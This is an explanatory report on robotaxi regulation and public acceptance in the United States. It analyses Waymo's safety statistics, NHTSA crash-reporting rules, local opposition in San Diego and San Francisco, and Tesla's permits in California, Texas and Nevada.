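Waymo reported that its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week by April 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who told AAA they would trust a self-driving vehicle rose by four percentage points.

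A robotaxi company doesn't need most people to like it. National polls include people who live hundreds of miles from the nearest robotaxi, and a few enthusiasts in each city can take many rides. Even if the 53 percent of drivers who told AAA they would avoid robotaxis all did so, nearly half would still be possible customers.

Ridership is also an imperfect measure of trust, because it depends partly on how many cars a company has, where it may drive them and what it charges. Waymo's ridership might have grown even faster if a Cruise car had not dragged a pedestrian, and Waymo reports its ridership too rarely to show whether riders stayed away for a week or two after a crash.

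The minority of people willing to ride in self-driving cars can provide enough customers, but the majority who are unwilling also vote. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. People who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were just as likely to think so as people who had not. Winning customers may therefore do little to reduce demand for local control. Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll* that Texans polled in June 2026 supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

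### San Diego opposed Waymo before it arrived

San Diego has no say over robotaxi permits, so Waymo's opponents there lobbied the state. Their campaign began in November 2025, when the company announced it would start service in the city in 2026. Two weeks later, the regional transit system's Taxi Advisory Committee voted to oppose the expansion of driverless vehicles. The committee's chair, city councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, argued that Waymo threatened the livelihoods of taxi and delivery drivers, according to Times of San Diego. Elo-Rivera also complained to ABC 10 News about "multi-billion dollar global corporations" taking money from ordinary people.

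In January 2026, the board of San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) voted almost unanimously to oppose Waymo's expansion without local regulation, KPBS reported in *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). The board planned to file formal protests against Waymo with the CPUC and the DMV, and to seek a ban on driverless cars serving airport travelers. It also asked the governor and legislature to let communities vote on whether to allow the cars, according to Times of San Diego (2026).

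Waymo had not yet started service in San Diego, so the board had no local record to judge. The argument about jobs also did not depend on how well Waymo's cars drove, because a perfectly safe robotaxi would threaten a taxi driver's income more than an unreliable one would.

Other residents worried about access. In March, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026) urged the city to ensure that Waymo did not worsen transport inequities for older people and people with disabilities. Blind people's organizations, by contrast, had supported the robotaxi companies in San Francisco. A company could address the board's concern by changing its service, for example by adding wheelchair-accessible cars, but nothing it did on the road would satisfy someone who objects to replacing drivers.

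By August, Waymo's driverless cars were on San Diego's streets. On September 14, the city council unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026) reported that the resolution also called for protecting workers affected by AI. Councilmembers Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert promoted it with labor leaders and transportation workers, and named Waymo, Zoox and Tesla.

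By then the campaign also had a safety argument. In *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, Trevellyan (2026) linked the vote to recent reports of driverless taxis getting in the way of first responders. The resolution endorsed the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies to coordinate with emergency services. Murga reported that the freeway ban in November gave local officials another safety argument.

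The reports about first responders may have persuaded some councilmembers, but they cannot explain how the opposition began, because the transit board had already been nearly unanimous eight months earlier. The resolution did not restrict Waymo, and any local power it helped create would apply to every company.

### San Francisco complained about what the cars did

San Francisco's politicians have mostly objected to specific incidents. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called on Waymo to explain why several of its taxis were stranded during a blackout in December 2025 and later asked about the traffic breakdown on July 4, 2026, according to KQED. Another supervisor, Jackie Fielder, questioned the cars' safety after one killed a neighborhood shop's cat. At a public hearing in March 2026, first responders told the Board of Supervisors that the vehicles could seriously endanger emergency services by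 blocking streets.

In late July, Mayor Daniel Lurie publicly backed a proposal in Congress on how every company's autonomous vehicles should behave around first responders. DiFeliciantonio said some San Franciscans who had once embraced the technology were starting to turn against it. That change is better evidence that companies' conduct affects public acceptance than anything in San Diego, because San Franciscans had seen the cars working for years before the blackout.

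A resolution before the Los Angeles City Council (2026) that April also cited driverless cars that obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency responders and broke traffic rules. Because it attributed these problems to "autonomous vehicles" in general, a company that had caused none of them would share the blame.

Opponents may have reasons they don't give in public. Neither the CPUC's test for approving a service nor the DMV's test for suspending a permit covers the loss of taxi drivers' jobs, so someone who mainly wants to protect those jobs has good reason to raise safety problems, such as blocked fire engines, instead.

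In 2024, San Francisco endorsed Senate Bill 915, which would have let California's local governments regulate autonomous vehicles. The Teamsters praised the city for prioritizing public safety. The union has an interest in protecting driving jobs, but that doesn't make the safety complaints false. The bill did not become law, so San Diego was still asking for the same power two years later.

Worry about job losses extends beyond unions and California. In a YouGov study of eight countries, Britons were the most wary of driverless cars, with 73 percent uneasy about them. British people feared job losses most, according to Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. A company can reduce opposition like San Francisco's by keeping its cars out of firefighters' way and explaining its failures promptly, but a better safety record may make little difference to people who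 mainly object to replacing drivers.

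## How much a safety record proves, and who can check it

A regulator comparing how two companies' robotaxis drive needs to know how many crashes each has had and over how many miles. Federal rules require companies to report the crashes but not the miles. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. Tesla and Zoox have not published enough for outsiders to calculate theirs.

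### What companies must report

NHTSA created the Standing General Order in June 2021, mainly to find defects that might need a recall. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers crashes on public roads if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact, so a company can't leave a crash out of its reports because the system switched off or a person took over just before it. The order also covers a collision between other road users if the company's car contributed to it or someone alleges that it did.

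| Deadline | Type of crash | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of it | Someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Driver assistance and automated driving |
| Five days after the company learns of it | A vehicle needs towing | Automated driving only |
| The 15th of the next month | Property damage is likely to exceed $1,000 | Automated driving only |
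| The 15th of the next month | Damage is smaller, but the company's car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Automated driving only |

The first version was stricter. It gave companies one day to report serious crashes, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021), and robotaxi companies had to report any physical contact, however slight. Since June 2025, robotaxi companies can leave out a minor bump from another car if the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less. Companies that sell driver assistance no longer have to report a crash just because a car needed towing. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the amendment "significantly eases" some obligations. A fall in reported crashes after that date could therefore come from the new thresholds rather than better driving.

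The order has never required companies to report mileage. It also covers only crashes, so a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything does not appear in the data. Most of San Francisco's complaints in 2023 were about incidents of that kind.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA has acknowledged that companies also made honest mistakes under earlier versions of the order, sometimes classifying driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

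### Why takeovers were a poor measure

For years, journalists and investors ranked developers by how far their cars drove, on average, before a safety driver took over, using figures from California's testing reports.

These averages were a poor guide to safety, partly because each company had to judge which takeovers counted. A company could also improve its average by testing on easy roads. Cautious companies raise their count by telling safety drivers to take over early, while a driver who is watching television, as Uber's was in Tempe, rarely takes over. The count also leaves out driving without a safety driver, which matters most to a robotaxi's passengers.

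A very large gap, like the one between Uber and Waymo before the Tempe crash, can still be informative, but a regulator would have learned almost nothing from the ranking of two companies at 10,000 and 15,000 miles.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same places. Its newest figures cover 271.3 million miles with no human driver, through June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

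The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. They also adjust the human injury rate upward because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo's count includes every crash in which one of its cars made contact, regardless of fault, unless the car was legally parked.

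| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are based on the number of crashes that Waymo's rates imply (about 3, 183 and 80). They account for chance variation, assuming that crashes are independent, but they treat the human benchmark as exactly right, so they don't account for error from a badly chosen benchmark.

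Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a reduction based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report says so, and lists a case as unknown until it gets the report. Even if three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

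Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies a lot by type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 for human drivers over the same distance. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. A careful driver can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car in front.

### Outside checks

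Waymo's own researchers produce the comparison and have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. Waymo also offers downloads of its mileage and a list of the federal crash reports it used, so anyone can check the crash count. The mileage is harder to check, but an 82 percent reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than fivefold.

Insurance claims are a useful check because they depend on someone asking for money, not on a company's description of a crash. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two claims studies, so neither is fully independent. In the first, covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In the second, covering 25 million miles, it had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. Part of that gap might have come from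 Waymo's newer cars, so the second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were nearly the same, at 86 and 90 percent.

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed about a quarter of these incidents, mostly because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it or there was no real crash, as when one car scraped its underside turning into a parking lot. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of them to the police.

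Sixty-four of those crashes involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95 percent interval: 60 to 75 percent). Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent. Waymo's car was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes. The researchers thought it was the main contributor in five and possibly in another five.

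Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases against Waymo. They still relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

The two analyses differ most on Austin, where Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and the IIHS researchers found a 3 percent higher rate of police-reportable crashes. But the IIHS figure for Austin is based on only two Waymo crashes, so San Francisco, with 25, is a better test. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, its largest reduction in any city. The IIHS researchers found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, a much smaller reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Counting only injury crashes raises their figure to about 76 percent.

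Much of the difference comes from the benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably because the IIHS averaged over the whole urbanized area, while Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the denser streets its cars use.

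Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a car that drives downtown should be compared with people who drive there. But the result then depends on a model of local risk that Waymo's own researchers built. A skeptical regulator could use the IIHS benchmark as the harder test, and Waymo would still pass it. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo still has about 74 percent fewer injury crashes across all its cities, compared with 82 percent fewer with the correction.

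Another complaint is about comparing robotaxis with the average driver. Streetsblog USA (2026) called that standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues note that it includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It also argues that the average is the right comparison for judging how robotaxis change the safety of a city's streets. That is reasonable if each robotaxi trip replaces a trip by an average driver. But many probably replace trips with professional drivers, whose crash rates are not public.

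Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no one inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. In the IIHS sample, 81 percent of the crashes involving empty Waymos damaged only property, compared with 55 percent when someone was inside. Waymo responds that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries, so empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction.

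The type of road is a more serious limit. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says it has too few miles, and none of its five cities gets much snow. So the 271 million miles don't show how Waymo's cars handle freeway construction zones, the problem that led California to bar them from freeways in November 2026.

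The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would make each result less certain, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. The concern about certainty is weakening as Waymo drives more. Waymo's published total rose by roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, about as many as the IIHS had for its whole study. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had nearly 190 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a separate estimate every quarter.

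### What zero crashes can show

Companies that have driven few miles tend to advertise that nothing has gone wrong. If crashes happen independently at a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *N* miles is *e*^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. So after *N* miles without a crash, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*N*, with 95 percent confidence.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Three divided by 380,000 is one incident every 127,000 miles, so Tesla's claim is compatible with a notable incident about once in the distance an American motorist drives in roughly ten years.

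How reassuring Tesla's result is depends on what "notable" means. If it means a crash with an injury, human drivers in the IIHS study had 1.49 per million miles, and at that rate an average driver would have a better than even chance of going 380,000 miles without one. If it means any police-reported crash, the chance would still be about one in five. The result is consistent with a safe system, but a system no safer than an average driver could easily have produced it too.

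Comparing death rates takes far more driving. About 1.1 people die in US traffic for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need roughly 275 million miles without a death. With one death, it would need about 430 million.

Waymo's total is close to the lower figure, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. The likely reason is that fatal crashes are rare. In the IIHS data, human drivers on comparable roads were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That rate is higher than the death rate partly because one fatal crash can involve several vehicles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's cars could have been in at most one, including crashes that other drivers caused, for the difference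 to be clear.

| Company | Published mileage | Injury crashes | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million driverless miles | Far fewer than human drivers | Far fewer, based on about three crashes | Too few miles to tell |
| Tesla, July 2026 | 380,000 unsupervised miles | Too few miles to tell | Too few miles to tell | Too few miles to tell |
| Tesla, December 2026 | 10 million miles, possibly including supervised driving | Enough miles if they were driverless and Tesla published matching crash counts | Too few miles to tell | Too few miles to tell |
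| Zoox | None that the IIHS could use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Tesla announced on December 2, 2026, that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* says it was unclear whether the total included supervised rides or testing before paid service began. This matters because employees may have prevented crashes during the supervised miles.

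If all 10 million miles had been driverless, human drivers would have had between 15 and 38 injury crashes over the same distance, depending on whether the benchmark is the IIHS's or Waymo's. That is enough for a company with a much lower rate to prove it. But human drivers would have had only about two serious-injury crashes, so even a perfect record would not show that Tesla's cars cause fewer of them.

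### What companies keep out of the public reports

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative, which describes what happened. The narrative matters most to researchers, because without it they often cannot tell whether a robotaxi hit someone or was hit while waiting at a light.

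Nearly all of the 977 narratives in the IIHS study had something blacked out, often a road name, but only two were too incomplete to judge. The study's method therefore worked for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. It would not have worked for Tesla's first robotaxi crashes in Austin in 2025, because Tesla claimed confidentiality for the entire narrative, while Waymo and Zoox published descriptions of their crashes.

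Tesla may have redacted its crash narratives for commercial reasons. Competitors can learn something about how the software makes decisions from a detailed account of a crash, and NHTSA allows companies to claim that such details are confidential. But Waymo has at least as much technology to protect, and it doesn't seem to have lost its lead by publishing its narratives. The redactions also left Tesla unable to prove publicly that other drivers had caused its crashes, if they had.

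Deadlines for crash reports are mandatory. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. That may well be true, and a late report is different from a false one, which is what led to Cruise's criminal charge. But anyone who counted Tesla's crashes before the late reports were filed would have got too low a number.

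### Does openness make a company look worse?

Crash counts can mislead unless they account for mileage and severity. Waymo had 488 of the 736 incidents in the IIHS sample, compared with 141 for Cruise and 53 for Zoox, which makes it look like the most dangerous company in the industry. But it had also driven much farther than the others, and the researchers judged 82 percent of its incidents too minor for a person to report.

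For Cruise, that share was 65 percent. Its crashes may have been more serious on average, or it may have reported fewer of the trivial ones. A regulator cannot tell which from the reports alone, and the two explanations have opposite implications. If companies had to report every scratch, one that fully complied would have looked more prone to crashes than one that did not. The $1,000 threshold reduces that disadvantage.

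Waymo's best argument is its low crash rate per mile, although its total crash count looks bad. Cruise said before its October 2023 crash that its cars had driven more than five million miles. If those miles were all driverless, its 41 police-reportable crashes without a human driver come to roughly eight per million miles, about six times Waymo's rate and three times that of people driving around San Francisco. This estimate is crude, because Cruise operated mostly in the dense city and never published mileage in a form that the IIHS could use. With proper mileage figures, the CPUC might have had a reason to treat the two companies differently in August 2023.

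Publishing mileage therefore helps companies that crash rarely, and those that crash often have good reason to withhold it. Withholding it doesn't prove that a company has a bad record, because a small fleet may have too few miles for a meaningful rate, and one unlucky crash could make a safe newcomer look dangerous. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that without mileage, it is impossible to know how often the other companies' cars crash.

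In an April 2026 letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location and to stop companies from redacting whole narratives. According to Mondaq, NHTSA had announced plans to propose a permanent version of its reporting order when the order was still due to expire in April 2026. The current version runs until April 2028. Unless NHTSA adds a mileage requirement, each company can decide whether the public learns its crash rate, and state officials who want that rate will have to demand mileage figures as a condition of their permits.

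## Tesla: no California test record, and approvals in Texas and Nevada

California requires developers to report the miles they drive under a testing permit, and Tesla has reported almost none. According to NDTV, it logged 562 autonomous miles in the state from 2016 to 2019 and none in the next six years. Waymo logged more than 13 million before it received permission to charge for driverless rides. Yet by December 2026 Tesla was running robotaxis in Texas and Florida, and Nevada had approved it for a fleet of up to 5,000.

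### One permit and no applications

In February 2026 Tesla held only California's entry-level permit, which allows testing with a safety driver. A DMV spokesperson said the company had not applied for any other.

In October 2024, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, complained to analysts about California's long approval process and said he would be "shocked" if Tesla did not get approved the following year. But Tesla did not apply for any approval in 2025. Bryant Walker Smith, who has consulted for the DMV, told reporters that Tesla was implying it was ready and the regulators were not, when the reverse was true.

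Tesla sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area through what it called a robotaxi service when it launched in July 2025. A human drives each car with the help of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance software. The CPUC and Tesla's customer disclosures both describe the service this way. Because the human remains responsible, the service needs none of the permits that Waymo spent years obtaining.

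Because of the same distinction, Tesla could develop self-driving software for years and report no test miles. Its customers and employees use driver assistance on California's roads every day, but the state doesn't count that as autonomous testing. The 562 miles are therefore a poor measure of how much Tesla has tested, though they do show how little evidence of driverless performance it has given the DMV.

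### The fight over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla's main dispute with the DMV has been about what the company told car buyers. In July 2022 the department filed two accusations, one against Tesla's license to manufacture cars and one against its license to sell them. It alleged that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were untrue or misleading because cars with those features could not drive themselves. It also objected to a passage on Tesla's website about trips that would require no action from the person in the driver's seat.

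Tesla also told drivers on its website that they had to supervise the car. The DMV argued that Tesla could not justify a claim by adding a disclaimer that contradicted it. Tesla replied that the department had known about the names for years without objecting, and that it had a free-speech right to use them.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. The judge considered "Full Self-Driving Capability" plainly false and "Autopilot" misleading because it was ambiguous, and proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its use of "Autopilot" before any sales suspension began.

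Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend either license. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding of false advertising.

The case took three and a half years and never stopped Tesla from making or selling cars. It led Tesla to change its advertising, probably because a month without sales in California would have cost the company far more than losing a testing permit it hardly used. The case decided nothing about robotaxis. The DMV had suspended Cruise partly for misrepresenting safety information about its driverless cars, but Tesla's advertisements described driver assistance, so the same rule may not cover them. Still, if Tesla applies for a driverless permit, the officials who review its certifications will know that a judge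 found it had misled customers about what its cars could do.

### Texas asks for a declaration

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, using 10 to 12 Model Y cars with an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Texas had no permit process it could have used to refuse the service. Under a 2017 law, a company could run a car with nobody inside if the car was insured and registered, carried a recording device, met federal standards and could obey traffic law. Cities could not add their own rules.

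The Texas legislature had just passed a law that would require state authorization. A group of Democratic legislators asked Tesla to wait until the law took effect in September, but Tesla went ahead. In January 2026 it began offering rides in parts of Austin with no employee in the car, according to *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026).

Since May 2026, companies have needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars commercially. An applicant declares that its cars:

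- can obey traffic law;
- carry a recording device;
- meet federal standards or have an exemption from them;
- can bring themselves to a safe state if the system fails;
- have the required title, registration and insurance.

A company must also have a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with its cars. Approval does not depend on miles driven, past crashes or permits lost in other states. A company with Cruise's history could sign the declaration as truthfully as Waymo if its current cars met the conditions. The main change is that Texas now issues an authorization that it can suspend if a company's cars prove dangerous.

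Tesla's service spread from Austin to Dallas and Houston, and then to Florida, which requires no driverless permit either. A crowd-sourced count cited by Kothari put the fleet at more than 1,300 cars in early December, the vast majority in Texas and Florida. Kothari points to the two states' lighter restrictions. These must have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Arizona's rules are about as light and few of Tesla's robotaxis operate there. Austin was also a convenient place to start because Tesla has its headquarters there.

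### A car without a steering wheel

Tesla's newest robotaxi, the two-door Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. It was operating in Austin and Dallas by December, and Tesla planned to introduce it in Miami on December 10.

Unlike the Model Y, the Cybercab raises the question of whether a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal can meet federal safety standards. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla needs no advance federal approval if it declares that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard. Since 2022, NHTSA's crash-protection standards have allowed for automated vehicles without a steering wheel. The brake pedal is harder to remove legally because the braking standard was written for brakes that a driver operates by foot. PBS said robotaxis "could" lose the pedal next.

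If the Cybercab fails to meet even one federal standard, Tesla needs an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Musk's pay package includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, so Tesla has a strong reason to rely on self-certification, or on changes to the standards, in the long term. Self-certification would also mean that no federal official had to review the software's driving record before the Cybercab entered service.

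### Nevada allows 10 cars, then 5,000

Nevada divides approval between two agencies. Asianet Newsable reported that Tesla first self-certified with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which then confirmed that the company could run self-driving cars on public roads. To charge fares, Tesla also needed a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority, which licenses passenger carriers.

The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) for Tesla, dated June 5, shows that the company asked for up to 5,000 vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, during its first 12 months. On July 27 the authority issued an interim order for 10 vehicles.

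*Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reports that the order confined the cars to an approved area along the Las Vegas Strip and barred passenger trips on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. Tesla could not pick anyone up within a quarter-mile of Harry Reid International Airport without further permission. It had to report crashes, system failures and disabled cars within five working days. The order also required "appropriate human supervision" under SAE standards. Gioino read this as stricter than what Tesla was doing in Austin. The wording is puzzling, though, because a Level 4 car by definition needs no human supervising its driving.

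Gioino suggested that the authority had started Tesla with only 10 cars because Zoox had a longer record in Las Vegas. Zoox was running about 50 cars there and had permission for 100. Headlines such as Electrek's *Nevada caps Tesla’s Vegas ‘Robotaxi’ fleet at 10* made Tesla's limit look like a rebuff.

That explanation seems unlikely given the timing of the full approval. On August 20, only 24 days after the interim order, the authority unanimously approved Tesla for 5,000 cars. As of the day before the vote, Tesla had not announced a start date for rides, so the commissioners had no record of it carrying passengers in Las Vegas to assess. If the authority had wanted to see how 10 cars behaved, it would have waited until they were in service.

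A spokesperson for the authority told Gioino that the 10 cars were an interim allowance until a hearing on the full request. Nevada uses interim orders for other carriers too. On July 21, a commissioner temporarily allowed Reno taxi companies to keep older cabs in service, pending the same August session. That item appears in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026), a large file of applications, objections and orders prepared for the session.

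### The caps matched the requests

The authority approved two other companies on August 20. Waymo had applied separately for up to 1,000 vehicles (*Notice of Application*, 2026).

| Company | Date of public notice | Vehicles requested for first year | Vehicles approved August 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Waymo | June 16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Aviari | July 13 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

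Nevada gave each company exactly the number of vehicles it had asked for, so Tesla's larger cap is no evidence that the state trusted Tesla more than Waymo. InsideEVs' *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis* nonetheless gave Tesla "the edge" in its full headline.

Tesla doesn't expect to reach its Nevada cap soon. Eric Early, the Cybercab's chief engineer, told the commissioners that Tesla would be "extremely happy" to have about 2,500 cars in the state within a year, EVwire reported. That would be nearly twice its American fleet in December. Asking for more than it needed doesn't seem to have hurt Tesla, and the company avoided having to return for a higher cap.

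Aviari is a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber, which stopped developing its own self-driving cars in 2020. Aviari applied on July 10 and won approval in just under six weeks. The findings in the order prepared for the vote cover the authority's jurisdiction, Aviari's fares and its app. They don't mention which driving system Aviari will use, how far that system has driven or what happened in Tempe. The order does refer to a determination of "operational or financial fitness", so the staff may have examined more than the findings describe. But Aviari and Waymo got the same cap, which shows how little Waymo's years of driverless service affected the result.

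### Why Nevada did not weigh the companies' records

In July, a group of taxi companies asked to intervene in Waymo's case and tried to make its past conduct an issue. Together, the companies manage more than 1,000 of the roughly 3,530 cabs authorized in Clark County. They cited three recent problems: Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because of a fault that sent some into closed highway construction zones, several of its cars had become stranded in San Francisco on July 4, and NHTSA had demanded information about robotaxis interfering with emergency crews.

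Vaughn Hartung, the authority's chairman, rejected the request on July 28. He wrote that even if the incidents had happened as described, Nevada's rules do not make a driving system's "historical safety performance" a criterion for a company's first permit.

His reasoning is based on how the law divides up the decision. The authority must issue a permit within 30 days once it has a complete application and finds that the company meets the requirements, which don't include a crash history. Vehicles are inspected later, before they enter service, and only an existing permit can be suspended or revoked. The legislature also barred the authority from applying its taxi law to robotaxi companies. The taxi companies had relied on that law's duty to promote safe service and its limits on taxi numbers.

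In August the companies tried again, this time against Aviari. Along with Waymo's problems, they cited Tesla's, including a federal investigation into whether Full Self-Driving detects when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. Hartung replied that another operator's record could not count against Aviari. He also pointed out that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, not the authority, regulates the driving technology.

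The Department of Motor Vehicles, however, had let Tesla certify itself. California's division of authority between the CPUC and the DMV had left a similar gap in 2023. Hartung's orders concerned Waymo and Aviari, but Tesla applied under the same chapter of Nevada law, so his interpretation would also apply to Tesla's first permit.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the applicants' claims. Waymo withheld parts of its application as confidential, and Hartung decided after reading the full version that each redaction was justified. The taxi companies had not received a copy of Aviari's application by the deadline for objecting to it. Hartung ruled that their public records request was a separate matter and did not delay the permit.

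The taxi companies had a commercial interest in keeping 7,000 robotaxis out of their market, and Hartung may well have read the law correctly. According to the Nevada Legislature (2026), the chapter's basic provisions date from 2017, when no American company had a commercial driverless service to judge. But the legislature has had years since then to add a safety criterion. Clark County has no vote on the permits, although a spokesperson told Gioino that the cars affect its fire department and airport.

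The authority can still act on what the companies do after they start operating. The companies must report crashes, and the commissioners required each one to give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry quoted its director, Kristopher Sanchez, as supporting a review of the rules as the companies expand. A company's record may therefore affect whether it keeps its Nevada permit, even though records did not affect who got one.

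### Do staged permits protect companies that already have them?

In written comments on the California DMV's proposed rules in 2025, Tesla questioned why companies had to test on the state's roads and complete a minimum number of miles. It also called the requirements to report crashes and system failures "overly burdensome".

The complaint about requiring test miles on local roads has some merit. Software trained in Texas keeps that training in California, yet a company with a long driverless record elsewhere would still have to build up test miles in the state while its established competitors can carry paying passengers. If the extra miles reveal little about safety, the requirement mainly protects those competitors.

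But the mileage is a small obstacle for Tesla. A hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would cover the 50,000 miles required for each testing phase in five days. Tesla could also afford the safety drivers, since investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion in February 2026. A start-up with three cars would need more than five months per phase at the same pace, so the objection is much stronger coming from a small company.

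Local testing also lets the DMV compare a company's reports with what police, firefighters and residents see on the same streets, and find out whether the company reports its failures honestly before passengers depend on it. Miles driven elsewhere do not allow that comparison, and neither do Tesla's supervised miles, however many there are. The DMV could reasonably compromise by giving partial credit for driverless miles in other states if the company opened its crash and mileage data to the agency. To qualify, Tesla would have to publish or share much more than it has so far.

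The argument about reporting is weaker. A company with more cars and more miles has more incidents to report, so Waymo does most of the reporting. Newcomers are partly at risk of embarrassment, since a few failures look bad when a company has driven only a short distance. That risk is a reason to present early figures carefully, but the regulator should still receive them.

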